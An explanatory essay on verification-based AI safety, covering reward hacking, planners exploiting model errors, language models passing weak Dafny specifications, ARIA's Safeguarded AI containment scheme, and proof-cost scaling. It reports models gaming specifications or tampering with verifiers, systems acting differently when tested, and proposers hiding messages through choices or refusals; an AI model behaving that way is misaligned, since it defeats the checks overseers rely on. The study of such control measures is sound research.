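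P(harm with the proposer) ≤ c × P(harm in ordinary behaviour)

A proposer that always submits the same script has c = 10,000, which gives a bound of 10. That is useless, since a probability can't exceed 1. A proposer that picks at random from the fastest 1,000 scripts has c = 10, so the risk is at most 0.01. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists limits on optimisation among the remedies for badly specified objectives. Such a limit sacrifices some speed, and somebody has to enforce it, because nobody can tell from a single script whether the proposer picked it at random.

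Reward functions can fail in the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) quotes a definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. In this definition, a proxy is a substitute for the true reward that correlates with it under a reference policy. The proxy is *hackable* if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, if the reference policy is the way people normally clean up disks, a proxy that correlates well with the true reward on past clean-ups can still be hackable.

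Developers can instead measure ε on the proposer's own outputs. In the example, one trial would be enough if the test machine runs the nightly job and somebody tries to read the tape the next morning. The proposer also has to behave the same way in tests as in use. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests can hardly rule out the possibility that a system detects the test environment and acts differently there.

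### Planners exploit errors too

The contrast with planning is only partial. A planner that minimises cost favours any error in its model that makes a plan's cost appear lower. If the modeller forgets that archiving requires a tape in the drive, the planner will leave out the loading step every time.

Documented cases come from planning models written by language models. *Iterative Formalization and Planning in Partially Observable Environments* (2025) examines 27 errors from failed runs in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Some action descriptions omitted the requirement that the agent hold an object before putting it somewhere, so a planner could skip fetching the object. In another case, the language model invented a wine bottle in a cabinet, and the planner found a plan that later failed in the simulator. The paper adds that successful runs can hide the same faults because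 no plan exposes them. *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023) likewise reports that when a model permits an invalid plan, its actions typically lack preconditions or effects.

A person can often spot such an error in the plan, for example when the agent puts down an object it never picked up. The error is harder to spot in a script that copies files to the loaded tape, because the script looks normal.

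Planners can also allow for errors that the modeller suspects. In *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011), the modeller lists preconditions and effects that an action might have and gives each a likelihood. Ten such possibilities produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete models, and the planner looks for a plan that works in the likely ones. If the modeller gives each tape a 0.001 chance of being overwritten, and the planner has no information about which tapes will be, then 0.999 is a fair estimate of a copy's chance of surviving. The estimate is no longer fair if a proposer with better information picked the tape, because its choice is evidence about the tape.

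### Proxies under optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had already studied this kind of selection in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021). In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, all of which compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could lower an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise one in its objective.

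In their example, a platform's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, varied content and community well-being. The squares of the four attributes cannot add up to more than 100. If each attribute is 5, the utility is 20. Suppose the objective counts only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero. The optimum is then about 7.1 for each of those two and zero for the others. Moving from 5 each to this optimum raises the objective from 10 to 14.1 but lowers the utility from 20 to 14.1.

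Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which optimizing any incomplete objective eventually leaves the person worse off without limit. Roughly, the world must become impossible or undesirable if pushed too far in any direction, and the unmentioned attributes must be able to fall far enough. One remedy they examine is for the agent to hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that any gain in its objective also benefits the person, but they concede that this is difficult when the set of attributes is large and unknown. The other is for the person to keep revising the objective, which works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. If the agent may waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

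Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a proxy can never mislead. Let J₁ be the expected proxy reward of a policy and J₂ its expected true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

For example, suppose a robot can clean three rooms that matter equally to its owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the one missing room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts. The second result depends on the robot having only eight policies, one for each combination of rooms. If the robot can also randomize among them with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if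 one of the two rewards is constant.

Joar Skalse was later co-lead author on "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", which cites both results. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" warns that a specification may have to be highly accurate to remain reliable when the system it constrains is good at planning.

### Programs that met the letter of a specification

Since 2025, researchers have observed this in models trained to write verified software. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a language model with 1 point for a program that passed the Dafny verifier and 0.1 for one that only compiled. The average reward on problems held back from training rose from 0.022 to 0.581.

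Tan then inspected the outputs for five of these problems. Some specifications were so weak that a program could satisfy them by returning a constant. Others contained a function that already computed the answer, so the program only had to call it. The model left the specifications unchanged, as the rules required, and the proofs were correct. Training would have reinforced any answer that passed, so these outputs do not show that the model recognised the intended tasks and avoided them. Tan did not measure how much of the rise came from these shortcuts.

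He then removed tasks with unfaithful, revealing or trivial specifications from a larger collection, leaving 1,149 of 2,334. After this, the best average reward on new problems was only 0.247, partly because the remaining tasks were harder. Some of the faults were visible in the collection's own paper, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), which shows a specification that relies on undefined functions.

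Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, address more direct ways to cheat. A model can weaken the specification, or tell the verifier to assume what the proof should establish. They therefore compare each submitted specification with the original and search the proof for unproved assumptions. If the model doesn't cheat, a complete proof scores between 2 and 3, and a partial attempt scores between 0 and 1. A program that passes because the model changed the specification scores at most 0, and one with a forbidden assumption scores at most −2.

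With this reward, the share of new problems that a model solved with a valid proof rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on one benchmark and from 56.3% to 100% on another, which has proofs about simplified models of real Python projects. When the agent also had to repair the projects themselves, 72.5% of its repairs passed tests it had not seen. The 100% and 72.5% figures come from different settings, but they show that a perfect record on the simplified models does not guarantee correct changes to the software. Comparing specifications would not have prevented Tan's shortcuts either, because it leaves a weak specification just as weak.

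Many weak specifications have a less troubling cause. *Re:Form* (2025) analyses 115 failures of models that wrote their own specifications. In 60 cases the specification was weaker than the correct one, but only four were trivial. The models mostly seem to have tried and failed to describe the program fully.

### When every accepted output is equally good

In the tape example, all 10,000 scripts satisfy the specification completely, as Dalrymple and colleagues require. Only the proposer's preference for speed gives it a reason to choose a harmful one.

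The verifier could remove the influence of that preference by demanding 1,000 different scripts, checking them all and picking one at random. Even if the proposer included all ten harmful scripts, the risk would be at most 10/1,000, or 0.01. The user gives up the fastest script in exchange. However, a proposer could turn one harmful script into 1,000 by changing its comments or variable names. The verifier would therefore have to count scripts as different only if they do different things, and it can recognise those differences only if the model represents them.

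### Leaving one acceptable answer

In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, David Dalrymple describes a way to limit the proposer's choices. A powerful AI system is kept in a sealed environment and receives only problems with a single correct answer. It can give that answer or withhold it, but it cannot pick an answer that serves some other purpose.

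His example is the design of a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and a hostile system could hide a message in the details of one. The specification therefore adds a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest surface and then the most even curvature. The system must also prove, within a scientific world model, that exactly one design is best and that it has found that design.

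A free choice among 10,000 scripts can carry about 13 bits of information. If only one answer is permitted, the answer carries none, but the option of refusing adds one bit per task. Over many tasks, the system could use refusals to help some projects and stall others. The proof could also carry information, since most theorems have many proofs. A small program should therefore check the proof, and people should not read it.

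With tie-breakers, as in classical planning, information outside the model no longer affects which output is chosen. For the disk agent, the author might ask for the script with the fewest commands and settle any remaining ties by alphabetical order. If neither rule is related to the nightly job, the chance of getting one of the ten harmful scripts returns to about 0.001. But if the author asks for the fewest tape changes, the unique answer may be a harmful script, and an honest proposer will then return it every time. Optimizing the higher-ranked criteria can also sacrifice properties the specification omits, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. The lightest mask that meets the listed requirements may tear after an hour if durability isn't one of them.

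Dalrymple himself calls the approach quite restrictive. He guesses that 5 to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write such specifications. He also limits it to uses where people can reliably audit the description of what counts as a hazard. He thinks the approach is technically feasible but no longer expects governments and companies to coordinate on it.

### Checking a program instead of an agent

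ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a less restrictive aim. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that it treats an AI system like uranium, which is dangerous but useful inside a containment vessel, rather than trying to prove that the system is safe. The system writes software, perhaps with small neural networks that each do one thing, and proves that the software meets stated criteria. People take only the verified software out of the container.

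The disk agent would then write a clean-up program for the user to run every night, and would never issue commands on the shared computer itself. Writing one program gives it fewer opportunities to exploit the model's errors than acting a thousand times would. An agent that observes the office can delete files just when the model is wrong, for example right after a colleague has taken a tape home. A program that reads only the file list and the tape catalogue can't react to what she did unless those records change. The user can also test the program on a scratch disk, confident that the same program will run later.

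Narrow tasks also allow simpler specifications. Dalrymple suggests verifying that a factory's robots make only masks, which is far easier than verifying that a genetic sequence is harmless.

A single selection can still cause harm. *DafnyCert* (2026) reports that a tool called IronSpec found ten specification bugs in six verified systems, each of which let an incorrect program pass verification. A proposer that favours such a program needs to get it accepted only once, and the user then runs it every night.

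In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but raises two objections to relying on it. He doubts that hand-written or generated code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so he expects people to keep using learned systems for those tasks. He also argues that only a simple loop separates a tool from an agent, because somebody will ask the tool for the best next action and carry it out automatically. The second objection also applies to Dalrymple's scheme. If the disk agent may submit a new program every minute, and each program depends on what the last one found, the sequence behaves much like the open-ended agent it was meant to replace. The user could allow only one new program a month, but would then have to wait for the next one even if a sudden change filled the disk in an hour.

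## How the cost grows with the model and the specification

If a user lets the disk agent submit a new clean-up program every minute, the verifier has to keep pace. Whether it can depends on how much work it takes to write the model, write the specification, find a safe plan or proof, and check it. The work doesn't grow at the same rate for each task. A bigger disk can make the search far harder without adding any writing, because the same description of the archiving action works for ten files or a million.

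### Short models, very long plans

Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (2026) explains that this means a program can decide the question using memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, and that every other problem in PSPACE can be translated efficiently into planning.

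Checking a plan can take a long time even when it needs little memory. For example, a model with 30 yes-or-no facts can work like a binary counter, with one action for each digit. When a digit is off and all lower digits are on, its action turns it on and turns the lower digits off. The shortest plan from "all off" to "all on" has 2³⁰ − 1 steps, or about a billion, and a validator has to go through every one. Checking is therefore fast relative to the length of the plan, but it can be slow relative to the size of the model.

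A divide-and-conquer strategy keeps the memory small. To check whether a billion-step plan exists, a program can try each possible state as the halfway point and check both halves the same way. After 30 halvings, only single steps remain. The program has to store only about 30 intermediate states at a time, although it may take impractically long to run.

Simplifying the actions hardly helps, because the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has one effect and at most two preconditions. *The Universal PDDL Domain* (2024) presents a model with only one action description. The start state lists the actions of some other planning problem as facts, and the one action looks up an entry in that list and applies it. An engineer can therefore predict almost nothing about how long the planner will need from the number of lines in a model.

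*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports that Bylander attributed the gap between this worst case and planners' practical success to methods that exploit the structure of a particular domain. The full disk has such structure. If there is plenty of tape, the agent can deal with each file separately, so 1,000 files take roughly 1,000 times as long as one. If the tapes are nearly full, the available actions are the same, but the agent has to work out which files fit on which tape, a packing problem that is hard in general.

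### Rules that need a long memory

An agent that shares the disk with a colleague needs a *strategy*, not just a list of actions. A strategy gives a response to everything she might do. Computing a strategy that satisfies a temporal formula whatever the colleague does is called *synthesis*, and it takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. For a formula of length n, the time can grow roughly like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

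The usual method first turns the formula into an automaton that monitors the run. Zaman and Neary (2026) note in *When Automata Meet Streams* that this translation alone can be doubly exponential. For example, a rule might require the clean-up to end with a combination of folder permissions that was in force at some earlier moment. Each folder is either open or closed, so n folders have 2ⁿ combinations. The automaton has to remember which combinations have occurred, and there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible sets of them. Three folders give 256 sets and five give over four billion, although each extra folder adds only a short clause to the formula.

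If the agent is the only cause of change, the planner can avoid building the whole monitor, and planning for such formulas stays in PSPACE. The colleague makes planning harder because the agent has to be ready for each of her possible moves without knowing which she will make.

Practical rule sets mostly avoid this. Since PDDL3 does not allow one operator inside another, most of its rules need a monitor with only two or three states. Twenty monitors with three states each still have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combined states, but the compilers described earlier keep a separate record for each rule and never write out the combinations in advance.

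### One description, 100 million actions

Most planners ground the problem before they search, so each new object adds concrete versions of the actions that can use it. For example, adding a tape creates new versions of an action that copies a file from a folder to a tape.

| Files | Folders | Tapes | Concrete copies of the action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 2 | 100 |
| 100 | 50 | 20 | 100,000 |
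| 1,000 | 500 | 200 | 100,000,000 |

Multiplying the number of objects of each kind by ten multiplies the number of actions by 1,000. Many of these actions are useless, since each file is in only one folder. If files never move between folders, a planner that detects this can reduce the last figure to 200,000. With four parameters, each tenfold increase in objects would have multiplied the number of actions by 10,000.

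Zaman and Neary measured in August 2026 where the time goes when safety rules enter the picture. Their planner controls a robot that handles objects in a kitchen, on a table and in a sorting task. It generates grasps and paths while it plans, so nobody can list all the objects beforehand. Compiling the rules' automata into the action descriptions took roughly 30 to 80 milliseconds per added rule, and the time grew in a straight line. (That holds for automata of bounded size, and it leaves out the cost of building them.)

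Grounding took the most time. Whenever a plan turns out to be geometrically impossible, the planner makes a new one and grounds the problem again, and each added rule slows every round. Search and path-generation times stayed flat because the planner drops a rule-breaking branch before computing its movements.

The way the compiler encodes a rule can matter more than the number of rules. Zaman and Neary's method allows an action that breaks a rule, but the action then deletes a token that the goal requires. They also tried the more obvious encoding, which forbids the action through its preconditions. If each of m rules offers d ways to comply, a common planning system may write out a copy of the action for every combination, up to dᵐ copies. With three ways and 15 rules, that is over 14 million copies of a single concrete action. In the sorting task, this version ran out of its three gigabytes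 of memory at 15 rules, before planning began.

They also compared seven compilers on 30 ordinary planning tasks with up to 128 rules each. Four solved all the tasks, including their own and TCORE, which grounds first. LiftedTCORE and LCC, whose compact output is easier to read, solved 22. On the storage tasks, these two compilers succeeded only with a single rule. A user with many rules may therefore have to choose between a compiled model that people can inspect and one that a planner can solve.

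### Models with chance, continuous quantities and people

The number of states in a world model similarly multiplies with each quantity added, a problem known as *state explosion*. A continuous quantity such as free disk space has infinitely many values, so a verifier often divides its range into cells. With 100 cells per quantity, four quantities give 100 million combinations and eight give ten thousand trillion. If the model includes chance, the verifier also has to average over the possible next states from each cell. If the probabilities are uncertain, the result has to hold for every probability the model allows.

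The number of states grows even faster when the model includes people. If the agent's safety depends on ten yes-or-no facts about what each colleague knows or intends, one colleague has 1,024 possible states and five colleagues together have more than a thousand trillion, not counting the states of files.

In her thesis, Ammann asks for a modelling language that covers continuous and infinite state spaces, chance, and uncertainty that nobody can assign a probability to. Such a language would let people describe more kinds of system, but it wouldn't make the proofs easier to find. Ammann concedes that we may not be able to find a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable. Her alternative is the *neural certificate*, in which a trained network serves as the danger function B from the tape example. Checking such a certificate in a large continuous model may itself take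 a lot of computation.

### Building from verified parts

Engineers have long avoided state explosion by verifying parts separately. In *assume-guarantee reasoning*, each part comes with an assumption about its surroundings and a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. Write ⟨P⟩ A ⟨Q⟩ for "if P holds, part A guarantees Q". In the simplest case, where one part feeds the next, the rule is:

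if ⟨P⟩ A ⟨Q⟩ and ⟨Q⟩ B ⟨R⟩, then ⟨P⟩ A with B ⟨R⟩

Ten parts with 1,000 states each have 10³⁰ combined states. Checking the parts separately means covering only 10,000 states, plus matching each part's guarantee to the next part's assumption. Ammann's programme relies heavily on this approach. The programme builds on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things connect, and is meant to produce a library of results about which properties still hold when models are joined.

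Safety proofs for separate parts can't be combined if one part violates an assumption in another part's proof. Suppose one program deletes a file from the disk if the tape holds a copy, while another deletes the copy from the tape if the file is on the disk. Each program keeps the file safe as long as nothing else changes either copy between its check and its deletion. If both run at once, each may find the other's copy and then delete its own, so the file is lost even though both proofs are correct. To catch this, someone has to compare each program's assumption with what every other program does, which takes 9,900 comparisons for 100 programs.

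Other properties depend on how the parts combine. Two agents may each prove that they leave enough room on the tape, even though there is room for only one of them. Small risks also add up across parts, just as a model's errors add up across steps.

The parts may also include old code that nobody has verified. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) built proofs for fixes to 500 real faults in Python projects. They verified only the new or changed code and wrote an assumed summary, called an axiom, for each existing function that code calls. One fault made a plotting library cut off part of a histogram. The fix calls an older function that selects points, and the proof assumes as an axiom that in one mode this function returns every point in order.

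A program tests each axiom on random and hand-picked inputs, and language models then try to refute it. To link the verified code to the Python that runs, the researchers compared the two on at least 100,000 generated inputs. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the axioms and this link rest on evidence rather than proof. The method reduces the work because the proof covers a few functions instead of the whole library, but an error in an untested case of one old function can invalidate the guarantee.

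### From person-years to machine hours

The best-known example of how much work proofs used to take is seL4, a *microkernel* (the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware). Zhang et al. (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, count 8,700 lines of C, about 600 lines of assembly code, and roughly 200,000 lines of proof, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals puts the effort at about 27 person-years, while *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025) gives 22. That works out to only 340 to 420 lines of code per person-year. CompCert, a verified compiler, took six person-years, and its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

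Verifying a million lines of code at seL4's rate would take between 2,000 and 3,000 person-years. ARIA notes that proof effort has scaled poorly with system size, so the true figure may be higher.

HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, put such components into real vehicles. Verified components, including seL4, withstood hired attackers' attempts to break into the vehicles' control systems, including those of a manned helicopter. A verified kernel is particularly useful because it can keep unverified programs apart without any proof about the rest of the software. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, now runs ARIA, so ARIA's account of the programme is not neutral.

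AI has since reduced the effort of writing the proof itself. On a 2025 benchmark with 12,504 specifications, off-the-shelf language models produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in a verifier for Rust and 27% in Lean. Tan's later inspection of weak specifications suggests treating such rates with some caution. In March 2026, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* reported that its system automatically proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 statements tested. When experts worked with the system, their proof-writing effort fell by 71.1% on average.

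Four months later, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) reported that an AI agent had proved all 4,257 *lemmas* (intermediate statements) in the core of Iris, a framework for proofs about programs that run in parallel and share memory. The system, Aria (unrelated to the British agency), gave Claude Opus 4.7 one lemma at a time with the human proof removed. A proof checker returned the exact error after each failed attempt. The agent proved 79% of the lemmas at the first attempt and finished in about 380 hours of model time. Even at one hour per lemma, an expert would have needed more than two years. Earlier systems had proved between 12% and 48% of the theorems in their benchmarks, which were mostly easier.

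The human proofs of Iris are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues answer that the model's proofs differ from the human ones except where the proof is trivial. As a further test, they gave it 72 lemmas to prove in Lean, and it proved them all. Nobody had yet proved these lemmas in Lean, though the same mathematics existed in Coq, the language of the original proofs.

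In that test, the Coq version states the material as 49 lemmas, which took 149 seconds each. The Lean version splits it into 72 smaller lemmas, which took 97 seconds each and succeeded at the first attempt more often (90% against 76%). Both versions took about two hours in total, so the smaller steps made the search more reliable but not faster overall. The agent did not choose these steps, because people had written the lemma statements.

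### How Britain's programme changed course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began before these results. Dalrymple's original thesis, from February 2024, describes a *gatekeeper*, an AI system that models the consequences of another system's actions and admits only those that stay within agreed limits. The programme had three parts, each meant to refute a sceptical claim:

- **Modelling tools**, against the claim that nobody can state formally what safety in the real world means.
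- **Machine learning**, against the claim that a system trained to satisfy such a statement could not compete economically.
- **Applications** such as electricity grids and supply chains, against the claim that nobody would use it.

Dalrymple also had a political aim. He argued that if governments believed this route would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of the value of unrestricted AI along the way, agreeing to follow it would become rational for them.

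For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned a single grant of £18 million, with applications due by 1 October 2025. It stopped the selection that autumn. Dalrymple said in ARIA's November interview that he would more likely than not have picked none of the teams. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities the grant was meant to fund would arrive without it. The money went to the modelling and proof tools instead. ARIA said it believed in the programme's vision as strongly as before.

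The programme next cancelled a second round of funding for *cyber-physical* applications, in which software controls physical processes. The funding was meant to show a way of deploying AI with much less risk than a general chat service. According to ARIA's programme page, the pace of progress had refuted the hypothesis that developers might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. First-round projects will continue as planned. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now tries to make society more resilient.

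In practice, the work starts with cybersecurity. ARIA offered £20 million in its May 2026 call for software with machine-checked security properties, and now lists eight funded projects. Under the call, teams work in eight-week cycles. They build and verify for six weeks, an independent group attacks the result for one week, and everyone reviews the findings in the last. The cycle includes attacks because, according to the call, a specification may be incomplete and an assumption may fail in use.

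These reasons, which are ARIA's own account of its decision, are about timing and politics. ARIA cancelled the call before anyone could try to verify the control of a national grid, so the change is poor evidence of whether the 2024 aim was feasible. Ammann still lists energy, transport and medical devices for later.

ARIA points out that the new field is easier to model. An attack through a network works by sending bits to a program, so engineers can in principle describe everything the program might do in response. To keep the problem this well defined, ARIA's call excludes attacks that rely on deceived employees, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers or physical leaks such as timing. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40% of the total cost of cyberattacks.

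### What cheap proofs leave to people

Suppose a verified clean-up program takes 100 working days: 10 for the model, 8 for the specification, 80 for the proof and 2 for checking. If AI cuts the proof work by 71%, as in the seL4 study, the total falls to 43 days. If the proof takes no time at all, the total falls to 20 days, and better proof search cannot reduce it further.

In the SWE-Proof experiments, Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 the 500 faults with different amounts of help and counted how many of its fixes passed the hidden tests.

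| Help the agent received | Faults fixed |
| --- | --- |
| None | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own specification | 83.8–85.6% |
| The places in the code that needed changing | 88.2% |
| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 94.0–96.2% |

The ranges cover three different verifiers. An agent that wrote its own specification nearly always proved its program correct, but doing so brought no benefit. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. They seldom described a function wrongly, but usually covered only some of the behaviour the task required, like a backup rule that omits the mail. The 56% is an estimate because the auditors were also language models, but a correct specification clearly helped.

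The researchers already had the right fix for every fault, so they had a correct specification, but a user who wants a new program has no right answer to start from. With the known fixes, the researchers' pipeline also worked on larger tasks, which involved nine functions on average instead of two, and it produced complete proofs in all three systems for 242 of these 266 tasks.

Proof search can help a little with writing the specification. Ma and colleagues changed one operator at a time in a correct program and checked that the specification rejected the altered versions. When proofs took a lot of work, few people could run thousands of such trials. A model is also easier to revise when proofs take little work. If an engineer adds the effect of wear on the tape drive to the model, an AI system can redo the old proofs overnight.

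Checking remains the smallest of the four costs, though it isn't negligible. Kan and colleagues stopped any proof step that ran for more than 300 seconds, because some would never have finished. Ammann expects proofs several orders of magnitude larger than today's and wants checkers that work in parallel and recheck only what has changed, which are both engineering problems with known approaches.

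Writing the model is harder to speed up, since much of the necessary information isn't written down in a usable form. ARIA notes that even for processors, the official description is often hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that are discovered only when two implementations disagree. In one early Safeguarded AI project, on the supply of medicines, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry while building its models. A language model could have drafted the questions and a first version of the model, but the people who run the supply chain would still have had to say where the draft was wrong.
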